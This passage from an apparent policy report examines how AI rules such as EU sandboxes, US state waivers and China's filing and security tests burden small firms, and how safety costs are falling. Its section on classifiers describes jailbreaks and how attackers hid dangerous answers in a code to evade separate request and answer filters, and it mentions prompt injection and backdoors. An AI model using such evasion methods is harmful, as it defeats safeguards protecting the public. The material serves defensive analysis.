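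Timing is harder to rule out, because a firm may apply just when its product is ready, which is also when investors become interested. Cornelli and colleagues found no difference in funding trends before entry and no link between a firm's entry date and its observable characteristics, but they could not observe how ready a product was. Most of the effect came in the first two quarters after entry, and by the fourth it was small and statistically insignificant. That fits their explanation that admission acts as a stamp of approval, but the same pattern would appear if firms applied shortly before a funding round.

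Other results suggest that the advice itself had some value. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because those executives already knew much of what the case officer could tell them. Smaller and younger firms gained more. Participants also attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from outside Britain, two groups that find it hardest to judge an unknown firm. The later version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also found that participants were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

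*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that after a start-up joined the FCA's sandbox, more firms entered its industry and the other firms there raised more money. This is encouraging because admission could have simply moved investment from firms outside the sandbox to firms inside it. However, the FCA may also have picked firms from industries that were about to grow.

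The effect is probably smaller for AI in Europe. A financial firm needs authorisation before it can trade, so a British participant is working towards a permit that investors value. The CV-sorting company needs no permit, and an exit report is a weaker signal to investors. The $700,000 is also money raised in exchange for shares, not a saving on compliance.

### Spain's pilot

Spain was the first EU country to run an AI sandbox. Firms with high-risk systems could apply from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 (*The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call*, 2024). The pilot began in April 2025 with 12 systems, according to Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025).

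Spain's AI sandbox closed on 12 June 2026. *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, reports 44 applications and 11 systems that finished. About one applicant in four therefore got a place. The firms received training and advice on the law, analysed and adapted their systems, and then checked whether the systems complied. The programme took about 14 months, or almost 17 counting from the application deadline.

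The ministry mentions 18 SMEs and six start-ups among the applicants but does not say how many of each it admitted. Its closing announcement also does not give the cost to the state, the hours participants spent or any estimate of what they saved. Comparing the 12 selected systems with the 32 rejected ones would be a start, but with so few firms the comparison could not reliably detect an effect as small as 15%.

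The pilot's main product for non-participants is a set of technical guides to the high-risk requirements. AESIA published them in December 2025, while the pilot was still running, to help firms until official technical standards are ready. The agency plans further sandbox rounds under a Spanish AI bill that the government approved in May 2026.

### Other EU countries and the new deadline

Few governments have followed. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, cites a count from August 2025. Only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were building one, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. These add up to 26 of the 27 member states. IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), a table from an association of privacy professionals, said many member states had already set theirs up, but this seems to have been wrong.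 The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (May 2026) still found only one in operation.

Germany has taken smaller steps. Its network regulator describes a simulated sandbox and participation in a European pilot project in Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

Governments had until 2 August 2026 to open a national sandbox, but the July 2026 amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. A country can meet it by sharing a sandbox with other countries.

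The new deadline leaves little time before the main high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a firm that applies immediately might not get an answer until 2 November. If its project then took as long as Spain's, it would finish in January 2029, more than a year after the duties began. The firm could delay its launch until then, or launch earlier and comply without the regulator's help. It could also run a real-world trial outside a sandbox, which the amendments now allow for more kinds of product.

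The amendments let the European Commission's AI Office open an EU-wide sandbox. The Commission had proposed starting one in 2028, but the adopted text sets no date. SMEs and small mid-caps would have priority, though few could use the sandbox because it is mainly for products built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. A start-up that builds on Meta's or OpenAI's model would have to apply to a national sandbox.

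In December 2026, EU governments also agreed on common principles for all kinds of regulatory sandboxes. Under the principles, countries should keep the administrative burden low for firms and officials, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are a recommendation, so they don't require any government to provide more sandbox places.

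### Utah and Texas

The American states of Utah and Texas go further than the EU and can relax the rules themselves. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an office that negotiates a separate agreement with each firm. Texas set up its programme through the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Programme | Relief during the test | Length | What still applies |
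|---|---|---|---|
| UK finance | Restricted authorisation to serve a limited number of customers | About six months | Regular reporting and safeguards for customers |
| EU AI Act | No fines if the firm follows the plan and guidance | Set in each plan | The Act's requirements and liability for harm |
| Utah | Negotiated terms, such as time to fix a violation or lower fines | Up to 12 months, with one extension | Any rule that the agreement does not relax |
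| Texas | No state prosecution under the rules waived for the test | Up to 36 months | The Act's bans, such as on AI designed to encourage self-harm |

A waiver can be worth much more than advice because it can let a company do what the ordinary rules forbid. In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement that allowed an AI from Doctronic, a health start-up, to renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, after an initial period of checks by doctors. An earlier participant, ElizaChat, was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers.

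Waivers also put more risk on the public, so Utah requires applicants to show that they have the technical skill and money to run the test responsibly. This is easier for a well-funded start-up than for a firm with eight staff.

No study seems to have compared participants in either programme with similar firms outside it, and there seems to be no published account of what participation costs a firm. Individual agreements show only what a state is willing to permit, not whether the firms did better or the tests were safe. Texas requires quarterly reports from participants and an annual report from the state, so better information may follow. IAPP also lists an approved sandbox in Delaware and a proposed one in Oklahoma.

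The waivers cover state rules, such as medical licensing, that apply to particular uses of AI. They do little to help a small model developer, which is already exempt from most duties under the state frontier laws.

### What a free place costs a small firm

SMEs in Europe can join a sandbox for free, but they still bear the cost of the work involved. Before Spain's pilot began, Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, quoted the head of an eight-person company as saying it had no lawyers. Justo Hidalgo of Adigital, a Spanish technology lobby group, expected the process to take months and be expensive, and suggested a government subsidy. Neither had taken part when they spoke, and Adigital had an interest in the subsidy, but the pilot did take months, as Hidalgo expected.

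A firm that assigns half of one employee's time to a 14-month sandbox project would spend about €37,000, based on the salary of about €64,000 a year implied by the 2021 study for the European Commission. At an eight-person company, this would also take up a sixteenth of the staff's time. The net cost is lower because the firm would have to do much of the same work to comply anyway, but if it later abandons the product, it loses the whole amount.

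A sandbox can reduce a firm's one-time cost of learning the rules, but it does little to reduce the yearly cost of following them. The firm must maintain its quality management system, keep logs and update its documents for as long as it sells the product. Its protection from fines ends when it leaves the sandbox.

The number of places is a bigger limit. If each of the 27 EU countries took 12 systems, as Spain did, they would serve 324 in each round. Under the AI Act, governments are supposed to keep up with demand, but a country that expands its sandbox has to hire more officials who understand both the law and the technology. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning, based on sandboxes in finance, that a shortage of resources and extra administrative work could outweigh the benefits.

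When sandbox places are scarce, the firms that get them can also gain an unfair advantage. *The Sandbox Paradox*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, warns of this in finance and recommends generous entry conditions and clear, uniform rules for participants. It also suggests letting industry groups manage entry for their members. That could reduce favouritism by officials, but a group dominated by large firms might be no fairer to newcomers. The danger is greater in Utah and Texas, where participants may legally sell something their rivals can't, than in the EU, where they mainly get better advice.

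Sandboxes also differ between countries, and Marcelin notes that firms might choose the least strict one. The AI Act encourages this by giving participation the same legal effect across the EU. The incentive should be limited as long as an exit report does not prove compliance, but making the report more valuable to small firms would also give them more reason to seek a lenient regulator.

### Developers of general-purpose and open-weight models

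European sandboxes are for AI systems, meaning finished or nearly finished products. The duties on general-purpose models are separate, and only the Commission can enforce them. A national regulator could advise a start-up on its medical chatbot, but it cannot decide whether the start-up has met its duties as the developer of the underlying model. This limit applies equally to closed developers such as Inception and open-weight developers such as Arcee.

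Sandboxes can't fully test open-weight models, whatever the size of the developer. They rely on a limited number of users, a fixed period and the power to stop the trial, and a developer loses all three once it publishes the weights. Officials could use a sandbox to watch tests on a model before release, including tests on versions with the safeguards removed, but these tests couldn't reproduce what thousands of people might do with the model over several years.

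A downstream firm can still benefit from a sandbox. For example, a start-up that builds exam-scoring software on an open model can take the software into a national sandbox and get advice on the high-risk rules. It would probably need documentation from the model's developer, and a large developer may publish more of this than a university group has time to write.

### What firms outside can learn

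Supporters can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that regulators also learn from sandboxes. Officials who have examined a dozen real products know where the law is unclear and can write better guidance for everyone. This practice might also spare later applicants the rounds of questions that PerceptIn faced over its self-driving vehicles.

The benefit to outsiders could easily exceed the benefit to participants. Suppose, for illustration, that Spain's guides saved each of 1,000 firms a tenth of the 343 hours that the 2021 study estimated for the five basic duties. At €32 an hour, the firms would save about €1.1 million in total, or roughly €92,000 for each of the pilot's 12 places. Nobody has yet measured how many firms use the guides or how much time they save.

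A regulator could write guides without a sandbox, by consulting firms and publishing drafts. A sandbox adds the most where officials can't tell from the text of the law how a requirement works in practice, for example how much logging is enough for a system that changes after sale. It adds less on political choices, such as how strict a rule should be.

How much outsiders learn also depends on what regulators publish. A full exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the regulator agree, and a firm may not want competitors to read about its mistakes. The Commission's draft would let regulators publish the main findings without confidential details, along with testing tools developed in the sandbox. Each national authority must publish a yearly report on its results and suggest changes to the rules where needed.

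Those suggestions could matter more than the guides if governments act on them. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal for the common principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If a sandbox shows that a requirement is pointless, the requirement could be removed, which would help the firms that never got a place. A sandbox that opens at the August 2027 deadline does not have to produce its first yearly report until August 2028, eight months after the high-risk duties begin for products like CV-sorting software.

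## China's filing and security assessment rules and smaller firms

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, usually requires a firm to let officials test a chatbot or image generator before offering it to the public. European sandboxes, in which officials examine a firm's product, are voluntary. The Chinese rules have no size or computation threshold that would exempt a start-up, but a firm that builds on a model someone else has already filed can use a lighter procedure.

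### Which services must file

Seven government departments issued China's interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the translation published by AGORA, cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. This includes access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model.

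The measures do not apply to companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, report in *平衡与发展* that the drafters added this exclusion in response to public comments. The lawyers expected it to greatly reduce the burden on research.

The filing duty applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which is a vague phrase. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found that officials generally apply the duty to all public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules, which is hardest on a firm with only one product.

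### From the first form to approval

A firm usually makes two filings. One, the algorithm filing, comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a firm ten working days after launch to describe its algorithm and assess its risks. AppInChina, which sells help with the process, says in *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* that the whole procedure takes 40 working days. Bit Wise's interviewees considered the filing largely a formality. Rules from 2023 on synthetic media extend the requirement to firms that only supply the technology, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). A small company that sells a voice generator to app makers may therefore have to file too.

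The model filing takes much more work. A guide from the city government of Guangzhou, 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes these steps:

1. The firm gets a form from the CAC's provincial office.
2. It tests its model and writes a security assessment report. It also submits its user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It gives officials test accounts, some with its added filters and some without.
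4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model falls short, the firm changes it and resubmits.
5. The national CAC reviews the documents and the technology again. It then issues a filing number or makes the firm file again.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who says many firms merely register their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators created something close to a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's description fits the model filing better, since officials test the model before release and can keep it offline.

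A firm whose product directly calls a filed model, through an API or otherwise, can register with the local CAC office instead of filing. Registration requires no security assessment report, but the Guangzhou guide lists the same remaining documents for both routes, including the keywords and test questions. The firm must then display the name and number of the model it uses.

The word "directly" matters to a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model, because its product runs on altered weights that nobody has filed. The start-up probably needs a full filing even if the original model has one. Under the EU's one-third rule for modifiers, most such start-ups would not have a provider's duties.

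### The tests in the national standard

The tests come from a national standard with two versions. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, published the earlier one, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English translation as State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The main numbers are the same in both.

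| Material | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, with weekly updates | None |
| Questions that may draw out risky content | 2,000, with monthly updates | At least 90% of answers to 1,000 sampled questions contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with monthly updates | It refuses at least 95% of 300 sampled questions |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, with monthly updates | It refuses at most 5% of 300 sampled questions |
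| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data checked by software | 10% of the total | At least 98% acceptable |

A firm must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The 90% requirement applies to what the model itself produces, so a firm can't meet it just by adding a filter.

The 2025 version of the standard moves most of these numbers into an appendix marked "for reference", but keeps the 90% pass rate as a requirement. CSET, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures. Ignoring the appendix would still be risky for a small firm, because the standard is meant to support the review of filings.

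### The minimum work for a small firm

The standard includes no time estimates, so the table uses an assumed time for each item. The table covers a firm whose model handles only text.

| Task | Items | Assumed time per item | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile and check keywords | 10,000 | 10 seconds | 28 |
| Write test questions | 3,000 | 3 minutes | 150 |
| Check training data by hand | 4,000 | 2 minutes | 133 |
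| Check answers by hand | 1,000 | 2 minutes | 33 |
| Check refusals | 600 | 30 seconds | 5 |
| Total | | | 349 |

That is about nine weeks' work for one employee. It is close to the 343 hours that Renda and colleagues estimated for five basic duties on a high-risk product in the EU. If every item took twice as long, the total would be about 700 hours. The estimate leaves out the algorithm filing, legal advice, staff to monitor the service, and any retraining after a failed test.

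Upkeep adds about 140 hours a year if the firm replaces 150 questions a month and spends an hour a week on keywords. The firm must also reassess the model after each important update.

Most of the cost of the security assessment is fixed. The manual check covers 4,000 items of training data whether the firm has a hundred thousand documents or ten billion, and a chatbot with a thousand users needs as many test questions as one with a hundred million. Only the software check grows with the amount of data, and it takes more computing time than staff time.

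### Political content and safety in the usual sense

The 31 risks include eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven violations of personal rights such as defamation. The other two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for services in sensitive fields such as medicine.

Three of the 31 are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state, harming national security or the country's image, and encouraging separatism. Two more, harmful false information and anything else the law prohibits, can be political depending on how officials apply them. The rest of that group, including terrorism and pornography, is similar to what companies elsewhere already filter.

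The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 of the 2,000 questions about risky content. The three plainly political risks account for 150 of the 1,130, or 13%, and adding the two ambiguous ones raises the share to 22%. The firm can divide the other 870 questions as it likes.

These shares probably understate how much of the work is political. The CAC does not publish its own tests, but Bit Wise's interviewees all expected content control to be a central part of those tests. Carnegie Endowment (2023) likewise describes information control as a central goal of China's early rules on algorithms and AI.

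A general chatbot also has to answer some political questions to pass the assessment. The questions it should answer must cover 13 topics, nine of which concern China itself, including its political system, history and national heroes. The firm has to train the model to discuss these topics acceptably, which is harder than blocking a list of words. A specialised model can refuse questions on topics it doesn't need, as a shipbuilding assistant might with history. This helps small firms that serve one industry.

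The list does not include any of the catastrophic dangers that the American frontier laws address. The 2024 version had one sentence urging firms to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but set no test for these. The requirements in the 2025 version omit that sentence, though they add regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Moonshot was addressing a danger outside the list when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

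A 90% pass rate also suits offensive text better than dangerous knowledge. A model that gave 100 harmful answers to 1,000 questions would pass, even if some of them explained how to make a weapon. The cost of a Chinese filing is therefore a poor guide to what tests for catastrophic risk would cost a small firm.

### How many services have filed

The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 model filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026. The table combines these totals with earlier official totals reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

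| Period | Model filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | Included in the next row |
| 2024 | 238 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 |
| Total | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings and registrations both grew quickly during 2026. In January and February the CAC accepted 48 filings and local offices accepted 46 registrations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Registrations moved ahead in July and August, with 133 compared with 124 filings, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). In September and October there were 224 registrations and 133 filings.

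Evidence on waiting times is old and limited. ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, written soon after the rules appeared, cites a news report that the process could take two to three months and that one employee contacted regulators almost three times a week. A start-up with enough money for a year would spend up to a quarter of that year waiting. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the process and reduce firms' costs. Average monthly filings have risen from about 20 in 2024 to 50 in 2026, but this could reflect more applicants as well as faster reviews.

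The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a firm can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again, but some firms may do this for a long time. Consultants offer to handle the process, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for their fees.

Enforcement makes it risky to skip the process. Two weeks before the 2023 measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked permits, according to 解 and 赵 (2023) in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that regulators acted against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. That is over six times the number of services that have completed a model filing or registration, though many of the products may have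 broken other rules.

### Large and small firms in the register

The official counts do not separate firms by size. The best substitute is Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, which combined the algorithm and model filings up to April 2025 and found 3,739 tools from roughly 2,000 companies. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had 66 of these tools, and Tencent had 52. The 20 well-known technology companies that Trivium lists had 341 in total, or 9%, and organisations with ties to the state had about 22%. At least two thirds therefore came from other companies, many of them presumably small.

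However, only 505 of the 3,739 were model filings, and the rest were the easier algorithm filings. Trivium suspects that most of the 971 tools described as "large models" are lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama. Small firms can get into the register, but few seem to train a model from scratch.

More recent figures from Guangdong, a southern province with a large technology industry, suggest that specialised firms also complete the harder filing. The province had 195 filed models by September 2026, and more than 90% served particular industries, according to 南都大数据研究院's *场景够密，服务够近！备案大模型企业何以扎根广东* (2026). Examples include assistants for shipyards and building managers. Company representatives praised a joint laboratory in the province that helps firms prepare their filings. But they spoke at the laboratory's own event, which also featured large companies such as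 the phone maker Honor, so their praise is weak evidence of what a small firm experiences without such help.

### A barrier or a working exemption?

ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* argues that China's filing and security assessment rules put a significant burden on providers. A small firm that can't spare nine weeks of staff time, or wait months for approval, has good reason to give up its own model and rent one from Alibaba or Baidu.

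The 2024 standard added to this pressure by requiring any service built on another company's model to use a filed one, which excluded unfiled foreign models. The model requirements in the 2025 version omit this clause, but the light route is still open only to users of filed models. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft both versions. This resembles Salop and Scheffman's example of a compulsory standard that costs a large firm almost nothing, although younger companies such as DeepSeek and MiniMax also helped draft the later one.

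The growth in registrations fits the critics' account, but it would also have happened if the light route were just a convenient exemption. Training a model costs far more than filing one, so most small firms would build on another company's model even without the filing rules. Some cities, including Shanghai, also subsidise this choice. Shanghai's economic planning and technology commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2026) offers vouchers towards the cost of using other companies' models, as well as vouchers for computing and data.

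Model filings have risen steadily, with more in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. This rise is harder to explain if filing is a severe barrier. If the full procedure were becoming impossible for small firms, filings should have stalled while registrations grew. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) also reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months. Only 403 services completed a model filing or registration in the same period, so most of the new companies either had nothing to file yet or had not filed.

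These figures don't count firms that gave up, or show how many firms would have launched their own models under lighter rules. Janßen and colleagues found that fewer new products launched after Europe's privacy law took effect, and the same may have happened in China.

The light route appears to be a partial exemption. If a registering firm can skip the checks of training data and answers, it saves about half of the 349 hours, but it still has to prepare keywords and questions. The rules are a bigger barrier for a small firm that wants to train or fine-tune a general chatbot for the public. Such a firm might sell to businesses or launch abroad first, as Bit Wise suggests some companies may do.

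### Publishing weights without running a service

The interim measures do not mention open weights. They regulate services that generate content for the public, and weights generate content only when someone runs them. The most natural reading is that a developer can publish weights without filing, while anyone who uses them to run a public service in mainland China has to file or register. This reading is open to some doubt because the research exclusion covers only organisations that have not provided a service to the public, and a regulator could argue that a public download is a service.

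The rules appear to let a university publish its model's weights without filing, but require it to file before opening a public demonstration. The EU treats publishing the weights as placing a model on the market. China's approach is closer to Slater's principle that duties should follow control, since whoever runs the model has to test and monitor it. It also moves the cost from the developer, which may be Alibaba, to the start-up that uses the weights.

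A start-up that builds on an open-weight model may benefit from some of the developer's compliance work. A model has to pass the content test without added filters, so a developer that runs a public service in China has to build much of the required behaviour into the weights. If the developer publishes the same weights, a small firm can start with a model that has already passed, though the firm would have to retest it after fine-tuning.

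The 2025 standard is stricter when a company installs a model on a phone or other device as part of a service. The company must review the output on the device, keep safety logs, and send updates and security patches when the device is online. A phone maker can meet these requirements, but a developer that has only published weights can't. The CAC's two most recent notices include ten filings for services that run on phones.

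The success of Chinese open-weight developers is good evidence that a country can have these rules and still produce some of the world's leading open models, but much weaker evidence about the burden on small firms. Large developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba have to file their public chatbots whether or not they also publish weights. Trivium found three entries each for Moonshot and DeepSeek. Even if each entry had taken 349 hours, each company's total would be about half a year's work for one employee, which is trivial for a company worth billions.

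The success of Chinese open-weight developers may be partly due to the limits of the rules. If publishing weights requires no filing, a developer can reach users worldwide while its Chinese service waits for approval. This helps a start-up less if its only product is a chatbot for Chinese consumers.

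## Who gains when safety methods become cheaper

Safety work gets cheaper as researchers find better methods, developers share tools and AI systems take over some tasks. Whether this helps small firms catch up with large ones depends on which costs fall and who can use the cheaper methods.

### Four ways the cost can change

The table starts from the earlier invented rule, which costs each firm €400,000 a year plus 2% of revenue, and changes one part of that cost at a time. Firms in this example earn a profit of 15% of revenue before compliance costs.

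| Change | Break-even revenue | Burden at €5 million revenue | Burden at €5 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €3.1 million | 10% | 2.01% |
| Fixed cost halves | €1.5 million | 6% | 2.00% |
| Variable cost halves | €2.9 million | 9% | 1.01% |
| Variable cost halves for hosted services only; figures for an open-weight firm | €3.1 million | 10% | 2.01% |
| Fixed cost per test halves, but regulators require twice as many tests | €3.1 million | 10% | 2.01% |
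| Fixed cost per test halves, but regulators require three times as many | €4.6 million | 14% | 2.01% |

When the fixed cost of compliance halves, a firm half the size can break even. A small firm and a large one each save €200,000, which is 4% of the small firm's revenue and a negligible share of the large firm's.

Halving the variable cost saves the small firm €50,000 and the large one €50 million, which is 1% of revenue for each. The small firm's profit rises by 20% and the large firm's by less than 8%, because fixed costs had left the small firm with a lower profit margin. Competition may force both to pass some of the saving on to customers.

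A saving that only hosted services can use may even hurt an open-weight developer. Suppose a firm with €5 million in revenue customises open models to run on its customers' own machines. If its hosted rivals save 1% and pass on three quarters of that by cutting prices 0.75%, and the firm has to match them, its profit falls from €250,000 to about €213,000.

### Classifiers on hosted models

The best-documented fall in cost is for misuse classifiers, filters trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what its Claude models may discuss. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse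 an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the cost of its safety classifiers. The first version judged requests and answers separately, so an attacker could hide a dangerous answer in a code that made sense only alongside the request. A single classifier that read both together caught more of these attacks but cost 50% more. Anthropic then added a cheaper classifier that screened traffic first and passed only about 10% of it to the more expensive one.

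The largest saving came from a probe, a simple formula that checks for signs of danger in the numbers the model already computes while writing an answer. The table applies the cost ratios reported by Cunningham and colleagues to the original 23.7%. The later figures are rough because the underlying models also changed.

| Design | Approximate extra computing |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 23.7% |
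| One classifier that reads both | 36% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 6.6% |
| Probe first, then a probe and classifier together | 0.9% |

The last figure is close to Anthropic's own estimate of about 1%. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, to 0.05%.

Suppose a hosted service spends 40% of its revenue on running its model. The first version would cost it about 9.5% of revenue and the new one 0.4%. The annual cost would fall from €474,000 to €20,000 for a service with €5 million in revenue, and from €474 million to €20 million for one with €5 billion.

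These figures exclude the cost of building the classifiers. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, which would cost about $250,000 at the consultant rate of $148 an hour used earlier. Adding one engineer at $250,000 a year brings the first-year cost to about $500,000. A start-up that spends $1 million a year on running its model would pay only $10,000 for the extra computing, so nearly all of its spending on the classifiers would be fixed. The new method is much cheaper for everyone to run, but the fixed cost that remains weighs most on small firms.

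The 1% may also be too low for a firm with a small model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, estimates the overhead from the amount of text each classifier reads and writes, using 1,000 sampled exchanges. The percentage therefore depends on how much the guarded model costs to run. Anthropic's 1% is for Claude Opus 4, a large model. If the same classifiers guarded a model that cost a fifth as much to run, the overhead could approach 5%.

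A start-up that builds its product on Claude has none of these problems, because Anthropic runs the classifiers as part of the service. A company that hosts an open-weight model can also use a probe, because having the weights lets it read the model's internal computations. The saving therefore goes to whoever hosts a model, but it doesn't make private copies of published weights safer.

### Free tools, shared tests and filtered data

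Small firms gain most from tools that reduce fixed costs. Suppose €150,000 of the €400,000 fixed cost in the invented example pays for writing safety tests, and a public body publishes a good set for free. The fixed cost falls to €250,000 and the break-even revenue to €1.9 million. If the firm has to hire someone at €100,000 a year to run the tests and interpret the results, it loses most of that benefit, because the break-even revenue rises back to €2.7 million.

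Existing free tools leave gaps. François and colleagues found few tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound, so a start-up selling a Polish voice assistant might still have to write many of its own. They also found only limited defences for AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Developers short of staff can turn part of a fixed cost into a variable one by buying a service such as Mistral's moderation service, which can check the output of other developers' models.

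Data filtering especially helps open-weight developers because it changes the weights themselves. Filtering cost only about $8,600 in the earlier estimate, so making it cheaper would save little. Sharing labelled examples may save more. If experts had to label 5,000 documents for a new danger, at five minutes each and $148 an hour, the work would cost about $62,000. Twenty developers doing this separately would spend about $1.2 million in total, but if one published its labels, the other 19 could skip most of the work.

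In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), all four of whom work at the AI firm Martian, propose making large developers supply something else that small ones lack, which is a small version of each frontier model. A company would have to publish this version, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, within three months of releasing the full model. Researchers could develop safety methods on the small version and transfer them to the large one. In one experiment they cite, researchers found an adjustment that suppressed a backdoor in a model with 500 million parameters. When they transferred it to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the backdoor's success rate fell from almost 100% to less than 5%. The experiment used less than $80 of computing.

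Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that producing and hosting a small, 8-billion-parameter version of a large model would cost $92,759. That seems too low, because they also want it trained on the same data as the large model. Their budget includes 5,700 chip-hours for the initial training, enough for about 170 billion tokens at the speed assumed earlier. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 chip-hours and cost $1.5 million at $3 an hour. The frontier companies that would pay this could still easily afford it. A bigger doubt is whether methods that work on the small model would also work on models hundreds of times larger, since the most detailed experiments they cite stop at 8 billion parameters.

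### Compliance work done by AI

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI systems will be able to do much of the work that AI rules require. These systems could run safety tests, attack other models to find weaknesses, watch for incidents, track changes in the law, draft transparency reports and answer regulators' questions. They could not guard a data centre, replace human testers where the law requires them, or shorten a mandatory waiting period.

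The paper proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once software can do the work it requires cheaply. In its example, a law would restrict the export of models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and could substantially help an untrained person create a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found a system that could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each. The system would also have to be available to every covered firm on fair terms and have false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each.

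At that price, the check would cost less than 0.1% of what a firm spent on training. The allowed errors could matter more. If a regulator checked 200 models and two were dangerous, the system could wrongly flag about two of the 198 harmless ones. Half of the flagged models would then be harmless, and a start-up whose only product was wrongly flagged would need money and experts to contest the result. The trigger also puts the public at risk, because dangerous abilities may arrive before the software that can detect them.

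Leading AI developers will probably have the best compliance software first, since they can use a new model internally before selling it. The saving from this head start would be small for a large developer. If automation cut the fixed cost of compliance from €400,000 to €100,000 a year, getting it six months early would save an extra €150,000. Once every developer could get the software at that cost, the break-even revenue would fall to about €770,000. The head start matters more if the software also shortens the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

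The price the small firm pays for the software matters more. If a single vendor charged €250,000 a year, the small firm's fixed cost would rise to €350,000 and its break-even revenue to €2.7 million, while a large developer with its own software would avoid the fee. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* warns that relying on a few vendors would concentrate the benefits among richer firms. It suggests approving such software for official purposes only when several vendors offer it, subsidising smaller laboratories, and giving compliance companies early access to restricted AI. A start-up might also be reluctant to show its unreleased model to a vendor that competes with it.

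### What large developers publish

Dario Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's strategy depends on others copying its safety work. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt published methods and match good practices to avoid losing staff and customers.

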